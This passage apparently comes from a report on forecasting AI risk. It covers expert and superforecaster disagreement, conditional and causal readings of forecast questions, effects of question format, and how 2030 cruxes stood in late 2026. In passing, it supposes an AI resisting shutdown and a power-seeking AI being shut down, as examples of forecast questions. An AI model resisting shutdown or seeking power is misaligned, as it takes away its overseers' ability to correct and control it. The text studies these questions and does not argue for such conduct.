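Cunningham could still be right about the public argument, where the most confident people expect AI to advance well beyond the rapid scenario. Few such people seem to have taken part. Among the participants, the written forecasts show a real division over AI's effects. Ten superforecasters expected growth of at least 5% a year to 2030 if progress was rapid, and their median forecast was that 30% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050. The superforecasters who expected slower growth forecast 59%.

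### Why economists and the public want different policies

The survey also asked whether the government should adopt six policies, and how each would affect growth and the labour force. Economists and the public disagreed most about a job guarantee, under which the federal government would fund a job paying at least $15 an hour for any adult who wanted one. Only 13.7% of economists supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. The gap was smaller for a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, which 37.4% of economists and 47.9% of the public supported. Most people in both groups supported retraining for displaced workers (71.8% and 78.5%).

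Different forecasts of the economy can't explain much of this, since the two groups' medians were close. Different forecasts of how the job guarantee would affect growth and the labour force can't explain much of it either.

| | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a job guarantee | 13.7% | 28.9% | 57.1% |
| Effect on annual growth by 2030 | None | None | +0.1 points |
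| Effect on share of adults in the labour force by 2030 | +1 to 2 points | +1.7 to 2 points | +2 points |

Superforecasters expected nearly the same effects as the public did but were half as likely as the public to support the policy. The economists thought a job guarantee would increase the labour force more than any of the other policies, but most of them opposed it. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on either measure, yet 62.3% supported it, some because they valued it as a source of social stability.

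Differences in belief could still explain the gap, because the economists' written reasons contain many beliefs that the two measures don't capture. Several doubted that officials could find useful work for people, or expected the scheme to draw workers away from more productive jobs. Someone who shared the public's values could oppose a job guarantee on those grounds. Values may matter as well, for example if the public cares more about security than efficiency. To separate beliefs from values, a survey would have to ask people whether they would support the policy if it worked as its advocates expect, and whether they would support it if it worked as its critics expect.

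### A fivefold rise in risk

In the ninth wave of the panel survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used the scenario method to ask about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The table gives the median expert forecasts.

| | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

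The institute summarises the result as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. This figure compares the risk in two scenarios and doesn't measure the gap between optimists and pessimists. If every expert had answered 2% for one scenario and 10% for the other, the ratio would still be five, though the experts might disagree only about how likely each scenario is.

The ratio of the medians may not describe any single expert either. Suppose one expert puts the risk by 2100 at 0.1% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, a second puts it at 2% and 3%, and a third puts it at 20% in both cases. The median is five times higher under rapid progress (10% instead of 2%), but the first expert's forecast is a hundred times higher, the second's is half as high again and the third's is the same.

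The ratio limits how far forecasts can differ because of disagreement about the pace of progress alone. If people agree that the risk is 2% under slow progress, 10% under rapid progress, and somewhere in between under moderate progress, their overall forecasts can differ by a factor of five only if one person is certain of slow progress and another is certain of rapid progress. Less extreme views produce a much smaller gap. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance would put the overall risk at 2.8%, and someone who gives it a 30% chance would put it at 4.4%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for a catastrophe of this size was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. Even complete disagreement about the pace could not have produced that gap if both groups had shared the panel's conditional forecasts.

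The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. It divided each person's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the total risk, then took the median of those ratios. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. People with high ratios argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while those with low ratios thought the other dangers were substantial by themselves.

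Experts were also more pessimistic about smaller harms when they assumed rapid progress. In that scenario, they gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. They expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress. Their forecasts for 2026 already differed, at $31 billion and $25 billion, although the scenarios describe AI in 2030. The experts seem to have inferred that a world with very capable AI in 2030 would already be ahead in 2026. This is one reason to be careful about interpreting such differences as effects of AI.

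### Faster research and its consequences

A pilot study that METR published in August 2025, with the institute's help, examined disagreement about two linked questions. The first was whether AI progress would speed up if AI systems matched top human researchers at AI research. The second was whether society would change drastically if it did. The participants were eight experts in AI or in forecasting its progress and ten superforecasters.

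The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to build a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. A model built with twice the computing power, and with algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, has four times the effective compute. The first question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress had become three times as fast. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

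The researchers then asked participants to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Assuming that AI outperformed humans on a set of day-long research tasks was much less informative, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but that is true only if AI succeeds. The experts' median barely moved when they assumed success, which suggests that failure might barely move it either, whereas the superforecasters would have to lower theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups gave AI a 30% chance of succeeding. By the law of total probability, failure would take the median superforecaster to 3.7% and leave the median expert at 19.8%.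 That 16-point gap is wider than the one between their original forecasts, so the question is less promising as a way to settle the dispute than the conditional medians suggest.

The second link divided the groups much more. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of the covid pandemic. For every event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. When the groups assumed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, their forecasts rose by similar proportions and the gap did not close. For example, if forecasts of 0.4% and 20% both doubled, the difference would grow from 19.6 to 39.2 percentage points.

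The written reasons suggest that the groups interpreted the condition differently, which may explain part of the gap that remained, as in the economic study. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme events either way. There were also only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several powers of ten, so one or two people could have changed the medians considerably. Still, the tournament and the economic survey, which had much larger groups, also found that most of the disagreement remained when participants assumed capable AI.

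### Agreement about epidemics

Conditional questions do not always expose a divide. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then revised the estimate for different AI abilities and safeguards. (Large language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

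| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The experts judged that these would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers to the questions about AI abilities.

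The forecasters may have agreed because the questions left less room for different pictures of the future. The event was only three years away, and each condition described a particular ability. The forecasters did not have to decide whether AI would seek power or whether humanity could survive it. The outcome was also far less severe than extinction, and superforecasters in the panel were not doubtful about limited disasters either.

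Participants agreed with each other, but most wrongly thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This error seriously affected the 0.3% figure. Someone who gave both median answers, a 0.3% risk overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026, could have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of passing by then, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI passed, anyone who had given those answers and stood by the conditional forecast should have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold, to 1.5%.

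The forecasters moved even closer together after seeing later evidence. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped novices do laboratory work in molecular biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after participants saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Participants in the 2022 tournament had also seen one another's forecasts, but had no new experiment to discuss. The trial may explain the difference, but because participants received its results together with the forecasts, we can't tell which of them mattered.

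## How the way of asking changes the answers

People's forecasts depend on what they believe, but also on the format of the question, the time they have to answer and how they interpret the question, as the dispute over the panel's vote-share question showed. Researchers who map disagreement treat each forecast as a record of belief, but some of these other effects are larger than the disagreements they set out to measure.

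### Percentages or odds

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public. According to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the respondents were college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. When the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to between one in 15 million and one in 30 million, depending on the account.

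Changing the format therefore reduced the median by a factor of roughly a million. By comparison, the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of six on the same question, and the two sides of the adversarial collaboration began a factor of 250 apart. The effect looks more modest in percentage points, at about 5 points, the same as the gap between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%.

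The organisers introduced odds and examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Odds make small numbers easier to express, since "one in a million" is simpler than 0.0001%. The examples may have taught people how rare some events are, or just drawn their answers towards tiny numbers. An experiment could separate these effects by asking four groups for percentages or odds, each with or without examples. To find out which format is more accurate, researchers could test all four versions on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning.

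Experts' forecasts might not fall as sharply. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it was probably smaller among tournament participants. Most of the experts already had considered views, and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The two groups gave nearly identical forecasts for asteroids and other natural causes, about 0.004%, which supports this view, at least for dangers with a long record. But the organisers also showed participants earlier expert estimates, which may have influenced their answers. Karger told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

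Some experienced forecasters in the adversarial collaboration struggled with tiny numbers. The sceptic who had raised a forecast tenfold to 0.00001% later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another answered questions that broke the route to catastrophe into steps, and their answers implied a probability about a hundredth of their direct forecast. They explained that they had been rounding up, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, but lowered their direct forecast only from 0.2% to 0.1%. A third had gone up to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a collapse of civilisation would count as well as extinction. They went back down to 0.2% after working out that an economy as small as the definition required would mean that at least 85% of humanity had died.

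The format of a question can also affect which danger looks greater. The tournament's public sample gave AI and nuclear war the same median chance, 2%, of causing extinction by 2100. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a different sample to choose the most likely cause of extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. The second question had no deadline, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable. But anyone who thinks nuclear war is slightly more likely than AI to cause extinction will give the two similar percentages and still choose nuclear war.

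One partial remedy is to keep the wording the same and watch for changes in the answers. Karger compares forecasts of existential risk with the surveys that have tracked professional forecasters' expectations of inflation for decades. If a format exaggerates everyone's answers by about the same proportion every year, researchers can still see whether people are becoming more worried. But if the format affects the public more than it affects superforecasters, researchers can't safely compare the two groups.

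### Ten minutes or an hour

Rosenberg and colleagues asked versions of three questions twice, first allowing ten minutes for an answer and later an hour. The table gives each side's median forecasts and the share of the median pair's disagreement that learning the answer to each question should remove.

| Event by 2030 | Time | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics | Disagreement removed |
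|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes two escalating disasters | 10 minutes | 9% | 0.20% | 37% | 0.32% | 1.01% |
| The same | 1 hour | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.30% | −0.89% |
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous abilities | 10 minutes | 40% | 1% | 20% | 0.25% | 5.69% |
| The same | 1 hour | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | 5.35% |
| The US adopts four of twelve AI policies | 10 minutes | 65% | 15% | 20% | 0.10% | −7.10% |
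| The US adopts five of them | 1 hour | 36% | 50% | 18% | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 25% at the start. In the quick answers, escalating disasters would raise it to 37%, but in the longer ones they would lower it to 17%. The sceptics' forecast after such disasters was 0.32% in the quick answers and rose to 1.30% in the longer ones. As a result, the two sides' forecasts differed by a factor of 116 in the quick answers and only 13 in the longer ones.

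The policy question changed even more. In the quick answers, the concerned group was much more confident than the sceptics that the policies would come, but with an hour to think, the sceptics were more confident. The sceptics' median more than tripled, even though the longer version required an extra policy, which should have made a yes less likely. The quick version was the second most divisive question in the study, while the longer version had almost no effect on the median pair's disagreement. Only the METR question gave a similar result both times.

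Extra time may not be the reason, because the researchers also added rules to the question about disasters, and only in the longer version. Under these rules, a fall in share prices would not count as damage. Drone attacks like those in Ukraine would not count either, because similar violence could have happened without AI, but a biological weapon that a terrorist could not have built without AI would. Leaving out stock-market losses should make the remaining disasters more serious, which might help explain why the sceptics' forecast rose but not why the concerned group's fell.

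The respondents also changed, with fewer of the concerned participants answering the ten-minute questions than the quick ones. One concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe after escalating disasters at 90% and another at 6%, so a few extra people could move the median a long way. The ten-minute questions also came later, after more discussion and more news about AI policy. The researchers had picked these questions because they looked promising in the quick round. Some questions look promising by luck, and their apparent value tends to shrink when people answer again.

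A better test would give everyone the same wording at the same time and randomly choose who answers quickly. Until someone runs one, quick forecasts are more useful for discarding weak questions than for ranking strong ones. They can still lead to useful questions being discarded, since the superforecasters who rated questions for the conditional trees saw no value in the one about deep-learning revenue until they had more time.

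### Two meanings of "if"

For each crux, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". A participant could read this causally, as "if this happened and everything else stayed the same, how much risk would there be?", or evidentially, as "if I learned that this had happened, what would I believe?" The same event can lower the probability of catastrophe under one reading and raise it under the other.

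Suppose Ines thinks AI has a 40% chance of looking alarming by 2030. She also thinks a new safety law would reduce the risk either way.

| | AI looks alarming (40%) | AI looks harmless (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 30% | 4% |

The law has a 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38% chance of passing, and most of that comes from the alarming case. If Ines learns only that it has passed, the forecast should be

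P(U|C) = (0.32 × 20% + 0.06 × 2%) / 0.38 = 17.2%

If it hasn't passed, the same method gives 7.4%. Ines should therefore be more worried on hearing about a law that makes everyone safer. For the causal question, we have to imagine someone imposing the law however AI looks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(C):

P(U|do(C)) = 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%

Without the law, the figure is 14.4%, so the law cuts the risk by 5.2 percentage points.

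Two people who both hold Ines's views would appear to disagree by 8 points if one gave the evidential answer and the other the causal one. The causal answer, 9.2%, would also mislead the researchers. If they combined it with Ines's overall forecast of 11.1% using the total probability formula, they would calculate a 12.2% risk without the law. They would then conclude that news of the law would reassure Ines, and her answers would still pass their coherence check.

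Most participants seem to have given the evidential answer. Xander, a concerned participant, would lower the forecast to about 25% after a year of 15% economic growth, reasoning that such growth would mean AGI had arrived and humanity had survived that year. Others found the exercise harder. Riley thought that a positive finding by METR would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that AI was advancing faster, and didn't know which effect would be larger. Yael, whose forecasts produced the study's headline 5% reduction in disagreement, was "really confused" by the question and admitted giving an answer that partly conflicted with another.

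The evidential reading is the right one for mapping disagreement, because VOI and VOD are about what people would believe after learning the answer. A government deciding whether to pass the law needs the causal reading. Researchers can ask for each in a separate, explicit question, although the adversarial collaboration didn't try this.

Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. In these markets, people bet on U, and the organiser cancels all the bets if C doesn't happen. Traders therefore have a financial reason to take account of everything that C would reveal, whether or not C causes it. On Manifold, for example, the forecast of extinction was much higher if developers shut down a power-seeking AI than if they didn't. A shutdown would reveal that a power-seeking AI had existed, which is alarming even if shutting it down was the right thing to do. The higher forecast is therefore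 not a reason to leave such systems running.

One solution is to decide by lottery whether C happens. Forecasters could then infer nothing else about the world from C, so the two readings would have the same answer. A company could do this with a minor policy, but nobody could do it with a war, and few legislatures would choose their AI laws by lottery.

### One wording, different events

People who share the evidential reading can still have different events in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with this point and illustrate it with the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system that holds off powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless incident that only technically counts as a yes.

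Suppose Lena and Marc agree that the risk of catastrophe would be 2% after a harmless incident and 40% after a serious one. Lena thinks that only 5% of the possible yes answers are serious, while Marc thinks 60% are. Their forecasts after a yes are then

Lena: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%

Marc: 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 40% = 24.8%

A survey would record Lena and Marc as disagreeing by 21 points about what a yes means, like Carla and Dev. But they would agree completely once they saw which kind of incident had happened. They disagree about what will happen, as Ana and Ben do. Several studies have found that groups remain far apart when they assume the same event or the same AI progress, and hidden disagreements like Lena and Marc's could explain some of that gap.

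The wording of the METR question probably affected some of the answers. The sceptic James thought a yes might mean the abilities existed in a "very weak" form. Kim would be far more worried after a yes, but said this depended on how real the result was and how far a model had merely passed some researchers' "toy model threshold". James and Kim might therefore react similarly to the same test report. Blake thought evaluators might push a model into passing under artificial conditions, and would have thought a yes far less likely if the question had required a model to show these abilities unprompted in the real world.

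The growth question may have had a similar problem. Stella's low forecast of catastrophe after explosive growth was based on the rule about human control, which is absent from Vincent's explanation. If Vincent overlooked the rule, some of their 59-point gap comes from reading the question differently.

Rosenberg and colleagues expect better wording to reduce this problem but not remove it. Researchers could also divide a yes into grades of seriousness, then ask forecasters for the chance of each grade and the risk that would follow. This would show that Lena and Marc agree about the consequences. But every extra grade requires two more forecasts from people who already find one conditional forecast difficult.

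### Consistent answers and real reactions

The researchers' coherence check removed only 2% of the sets of forecasts, which the researchers thought was about what one would expect from competent people making a few honest mistakes. But participants had already had a chance to correct their answers, so the 2% doesn't measure how often they contradicted themselves at first.

The check is also much stricter for sceptics. Suppose someone whose forecast of catastrophe is p chooses P(C) and P(U|C) at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Their answers are incoherent if the two numbers multiply to more than p, and the chance of avoiding that is p × (1 − ln p). For someone with a forecast of 25%, this is 60%. A few of the remaining answers also fail because they imply a forecast above 100% if C doesn't happen, so about 56% of random answers would pass, compared with fewer than 1% for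 someone with a forecast of 0.1%.

A sceptic can still pass the coherence check without any effort by saying that C would make no difference, because that answer is always coherent. Sceptics gave it often. On the question about alignment researchers halving their forecasts, seven of the nine who answered said they wouldn't change their own. Some had good reasons, but the check can't distinguish a considered "no change" from a careless one.

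Comparing how people react to events with how they said they would react is a harder test. Rosenberg and colleagues say the concerned participants' reactions to policy news during the study "seem inconsistent" with the small effect those participants expected from new AI policies.

The two are more consistent than they look. In the quick round, the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that the US would adopt at least four of the policies. Someone who expects a yes that strongly can't move much when it comes, because by the law of total probability, a yes can lower their forecast by only 0.35/0.65, or about 54%, as much as a no would raise it. In the spring of 2023, participants were reacting instead to a sudden rise in public and official concern. The expected effect was also larger for the longer policy question, where the forecast chance of a yes was only 36%. The concerned group's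 median forecast was 18% if the US adopted five policies and 27.8% if it didn't.

The study therefore gives only weak evidence about whether people can predict their own reactions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that there is little evidence on the accuracy of conditional forecasts, and that people who make them rarely get clear feedback. Researchers running a monthly panel could collect such evidence quickly. They could ask members how an event due within weeks would change their long-range forecast, wait for the event, and then ask for that forecast again without reminding them what they had said. A control group that never saw the conditional question would show whether asking it had changed the later answers.

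## What happened when the questions resolved

Researchers know little about whether people react to events as they predict they will, but they can check people's forecasts of the events. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, a count that presumably treats each deadline as a separate question. The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

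Experts and superforecasters did about equally well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart. This gap, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, near the 3rd percentile.

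Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

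### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on a mathematics test (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on a general knowledge test (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on a reading test (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
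| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad was the biggest surprise. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts had expected an AI system to win gold in 2030, and superforecasters had expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, since unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably led to all of them. Together they therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps 3 to 1, little more than a single outcome would. If they had been independent, multiplying the four ratios would have given odds of about 65 to 1.

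Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts may simply expect faster technological change than superforecasters do, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, but six outcomes are too few to tell.

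### Were the better forecasters more worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' short-term accuracy was related to their forecasts of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that accuracy and long-term judgement are unrelated. Each participant answered only some of the questions, so their accuracy scores are noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Even with perfectly measured scores for all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would not have been statistically significant.

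Still, the result weakens a common argument on each side. One is that people should trust superforecasters about extinction because of their record on short-term questions, but in this tournament they were no more accurate than the experts overall and less accurate about AI. The other is that people should trust the experts because AI surprised them less. If being less surprised were a good guide to the long-term danger, one might expect the more accurate participants to have been more worried, but they were not.

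The benchmark results also bear on only part of the dispute. They should raise the risk forecasts of people who thought AI was safe because progress would be slow, but not those of people who already expected very capable AI and thought society would keep it under control.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). Both groups think a no is much more likely, so they should expect to learn almost nothing from the answer about which group is the better judge.

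### Two Millennium problems in three months

More recently, the monthly panel answered a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved when the panel answered in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. For 2030, the experts' figure was 20%, according to a summary by Victoria Bazir.

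The wait was much shorter. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid motion. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis describes a pattern that governs how prime numbers are distributed, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

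Specialists were as surprised as forecasters. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October, OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even that. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

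One surprise doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, since a fifth of events given a 20% chance should happen. But the timing makes the forecast look worse, because someone who spread a 20% chance evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2030 would have given only about 5% to a solution by November 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster said the question hadn't felt any harder than the others.

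Checking forecasts early makes forecasters look worse than they are. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. The first results are therefore always events that happened, many of them surprising, and forecasters only get credit later for correctly predicting that something wouldn't happen.

Forecasts of METR's time-horizon benchmark became outdated even faster. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median forecasts for the time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

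The record was already above the public's forecast, with more than seven months to go. A further rise of 13% would take it past the other two forecasts as well, so all three were very probably too low. Forecasters had to guess which models METR would test as well as how capable those models would be, so part of the error may have come from misjudging METR's schedule rather than AI progress.

The benchmark may also be getting too easy to measure the latest models reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that its updated task set contains relatively few tasks these models can't do. With so few hard tasks, a model's score depends heavily on each one, so forecasters could correctly predict how capable models become and still miss the published number.

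### The 2030 cruxes in December 2026

The adversarial collaboration's near-term cruxes have about three years left before they resolve. The table shows the original median forecasts for six of them, and each side's forecast of existential catastrophe if the answer turned out to be yes or no. The starting median forecasts of catastrophe were 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the sceptics.

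| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Catastrophe after yes / no, concerned | Catastrophe after yes / no, sceptics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Happened |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% | Close |
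| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% | Disputable |
| METR or a similar group finds three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.78% | 1.00% / 0.10% | Disputable |
| US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Open |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 5% | 10% / 25.79% | 0.05% / 0.11% | No sign of it |

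The mathematics question would resolve yes if AI was responsible for solving a Millennium problem, one of the problems David Hilbert listed in 1900, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. AI counted as "responsible" if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. The panel would have little reason to say no, because Alpöge chose the general direction but Claude developed the arguments and far surpassed him in the final stages, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

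The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, so their Brier score was better, 0.64 against 0.81. The more worried group had forecast AI progress better in the tournament, but here the less worried group did. This is another reason not to treat optimism about AI's abilities as a sign of fear about its effects.

AI has also nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The humans won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

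Others rate AI as equal to skilled human forecasters or slightly better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) cites the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its own benchmark. (De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents.) Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But parity isn't enough for this crux, which requires an AI system to be more accurate than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 set questions, half of which lack the long data series that make forecasting easier.

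The study of cruxes depends on conditional questions, which are still harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute found AI systems significantly worse at them about a year earlier, and that specialists think these systems still trail the top superforecasters.

The answer to the coding question depends on what "reliably" means. The Riemann proof's 17 million lines, far more code than the question requires, passed every check. But Lean rejects any faulty step, so an AI system can keep trying until its work passes. Most software has no equivalent check, and a program can run without errors while doing the wrong thing. The May time-horizon result also came with a failure rate of one in five. The answer would hardly change the sceptics' views, because their median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% whether the question resolved yes or no.

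The question about dangerous abilities could change the sceptics' minds the most, since a yes would raise their median forecast tenfold. Some members of the monthly panel have taken Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI has become dangerously capable. That decision doesn't resolve the question, because an evaluator has to find all three abilities in the real world or in a close simulation. Each evaluator also sets its own standard of success. If two evaluators disagree, a panel has to work out what most evaluators believe, so the answer could remain in dispute even after a positive finding.

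The question on compulsory testing in the United States had no value as a crux for the median participant on either side, but it is one of the study's best for comparing how well the two sides understood American politics. The concerned group's forecast was 80% and the sceptics' was 10%, so a yes would favour the concerned group by 8 to 1 and a no would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1.

Both sides would be relieved if the investment question resolved yes, but investment has been moving away from that outcome. A related measure, private investment in AI, reached $130 billion in 2024, and the panel's median expert expected $260 billion by 2030. Murphy and colleagues mention that these figures may exclude companies' internal research, government funding and data centres, so total spending may be much higher.

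### Have the two sides moved as they said they would?

Answering this properly would take new forecasts from the same 22 people. Two of the sceptics who later rated questions for the conditional trees became more worried, but well before any of these events.

If participants revised their forecasts as they said they would in response to the mathematics question, the medians would be 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, the same as when the study ended in May 2023. The question was worth 0.29% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. Unfortunately for researchers, the clearest result so far is on a question that hardly anyone thought would matter.

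Some people outside the study reacted much more strongly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI, by contrast, raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Like Carla and Dev, the two sides agree about what happened but disagree about what it means.

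Yudkowsky's reaction also suggests that the concerned participants may have misjudged how they would react. Their published median was 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no, so they expected the solution of a famous problem to be mildly reassuring, if anything. These medians come from a few people's ten-minute forecasts, and the two figures may come from different participants. A new survey could show whether the event did reassure them.

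Opinion in the monthly panel was already shifting before the results in mathematics. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be that of a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most popular answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". But these answers are about how much AI will matter, and someone can expect a larger impact without becoming more worried about catastrophe.

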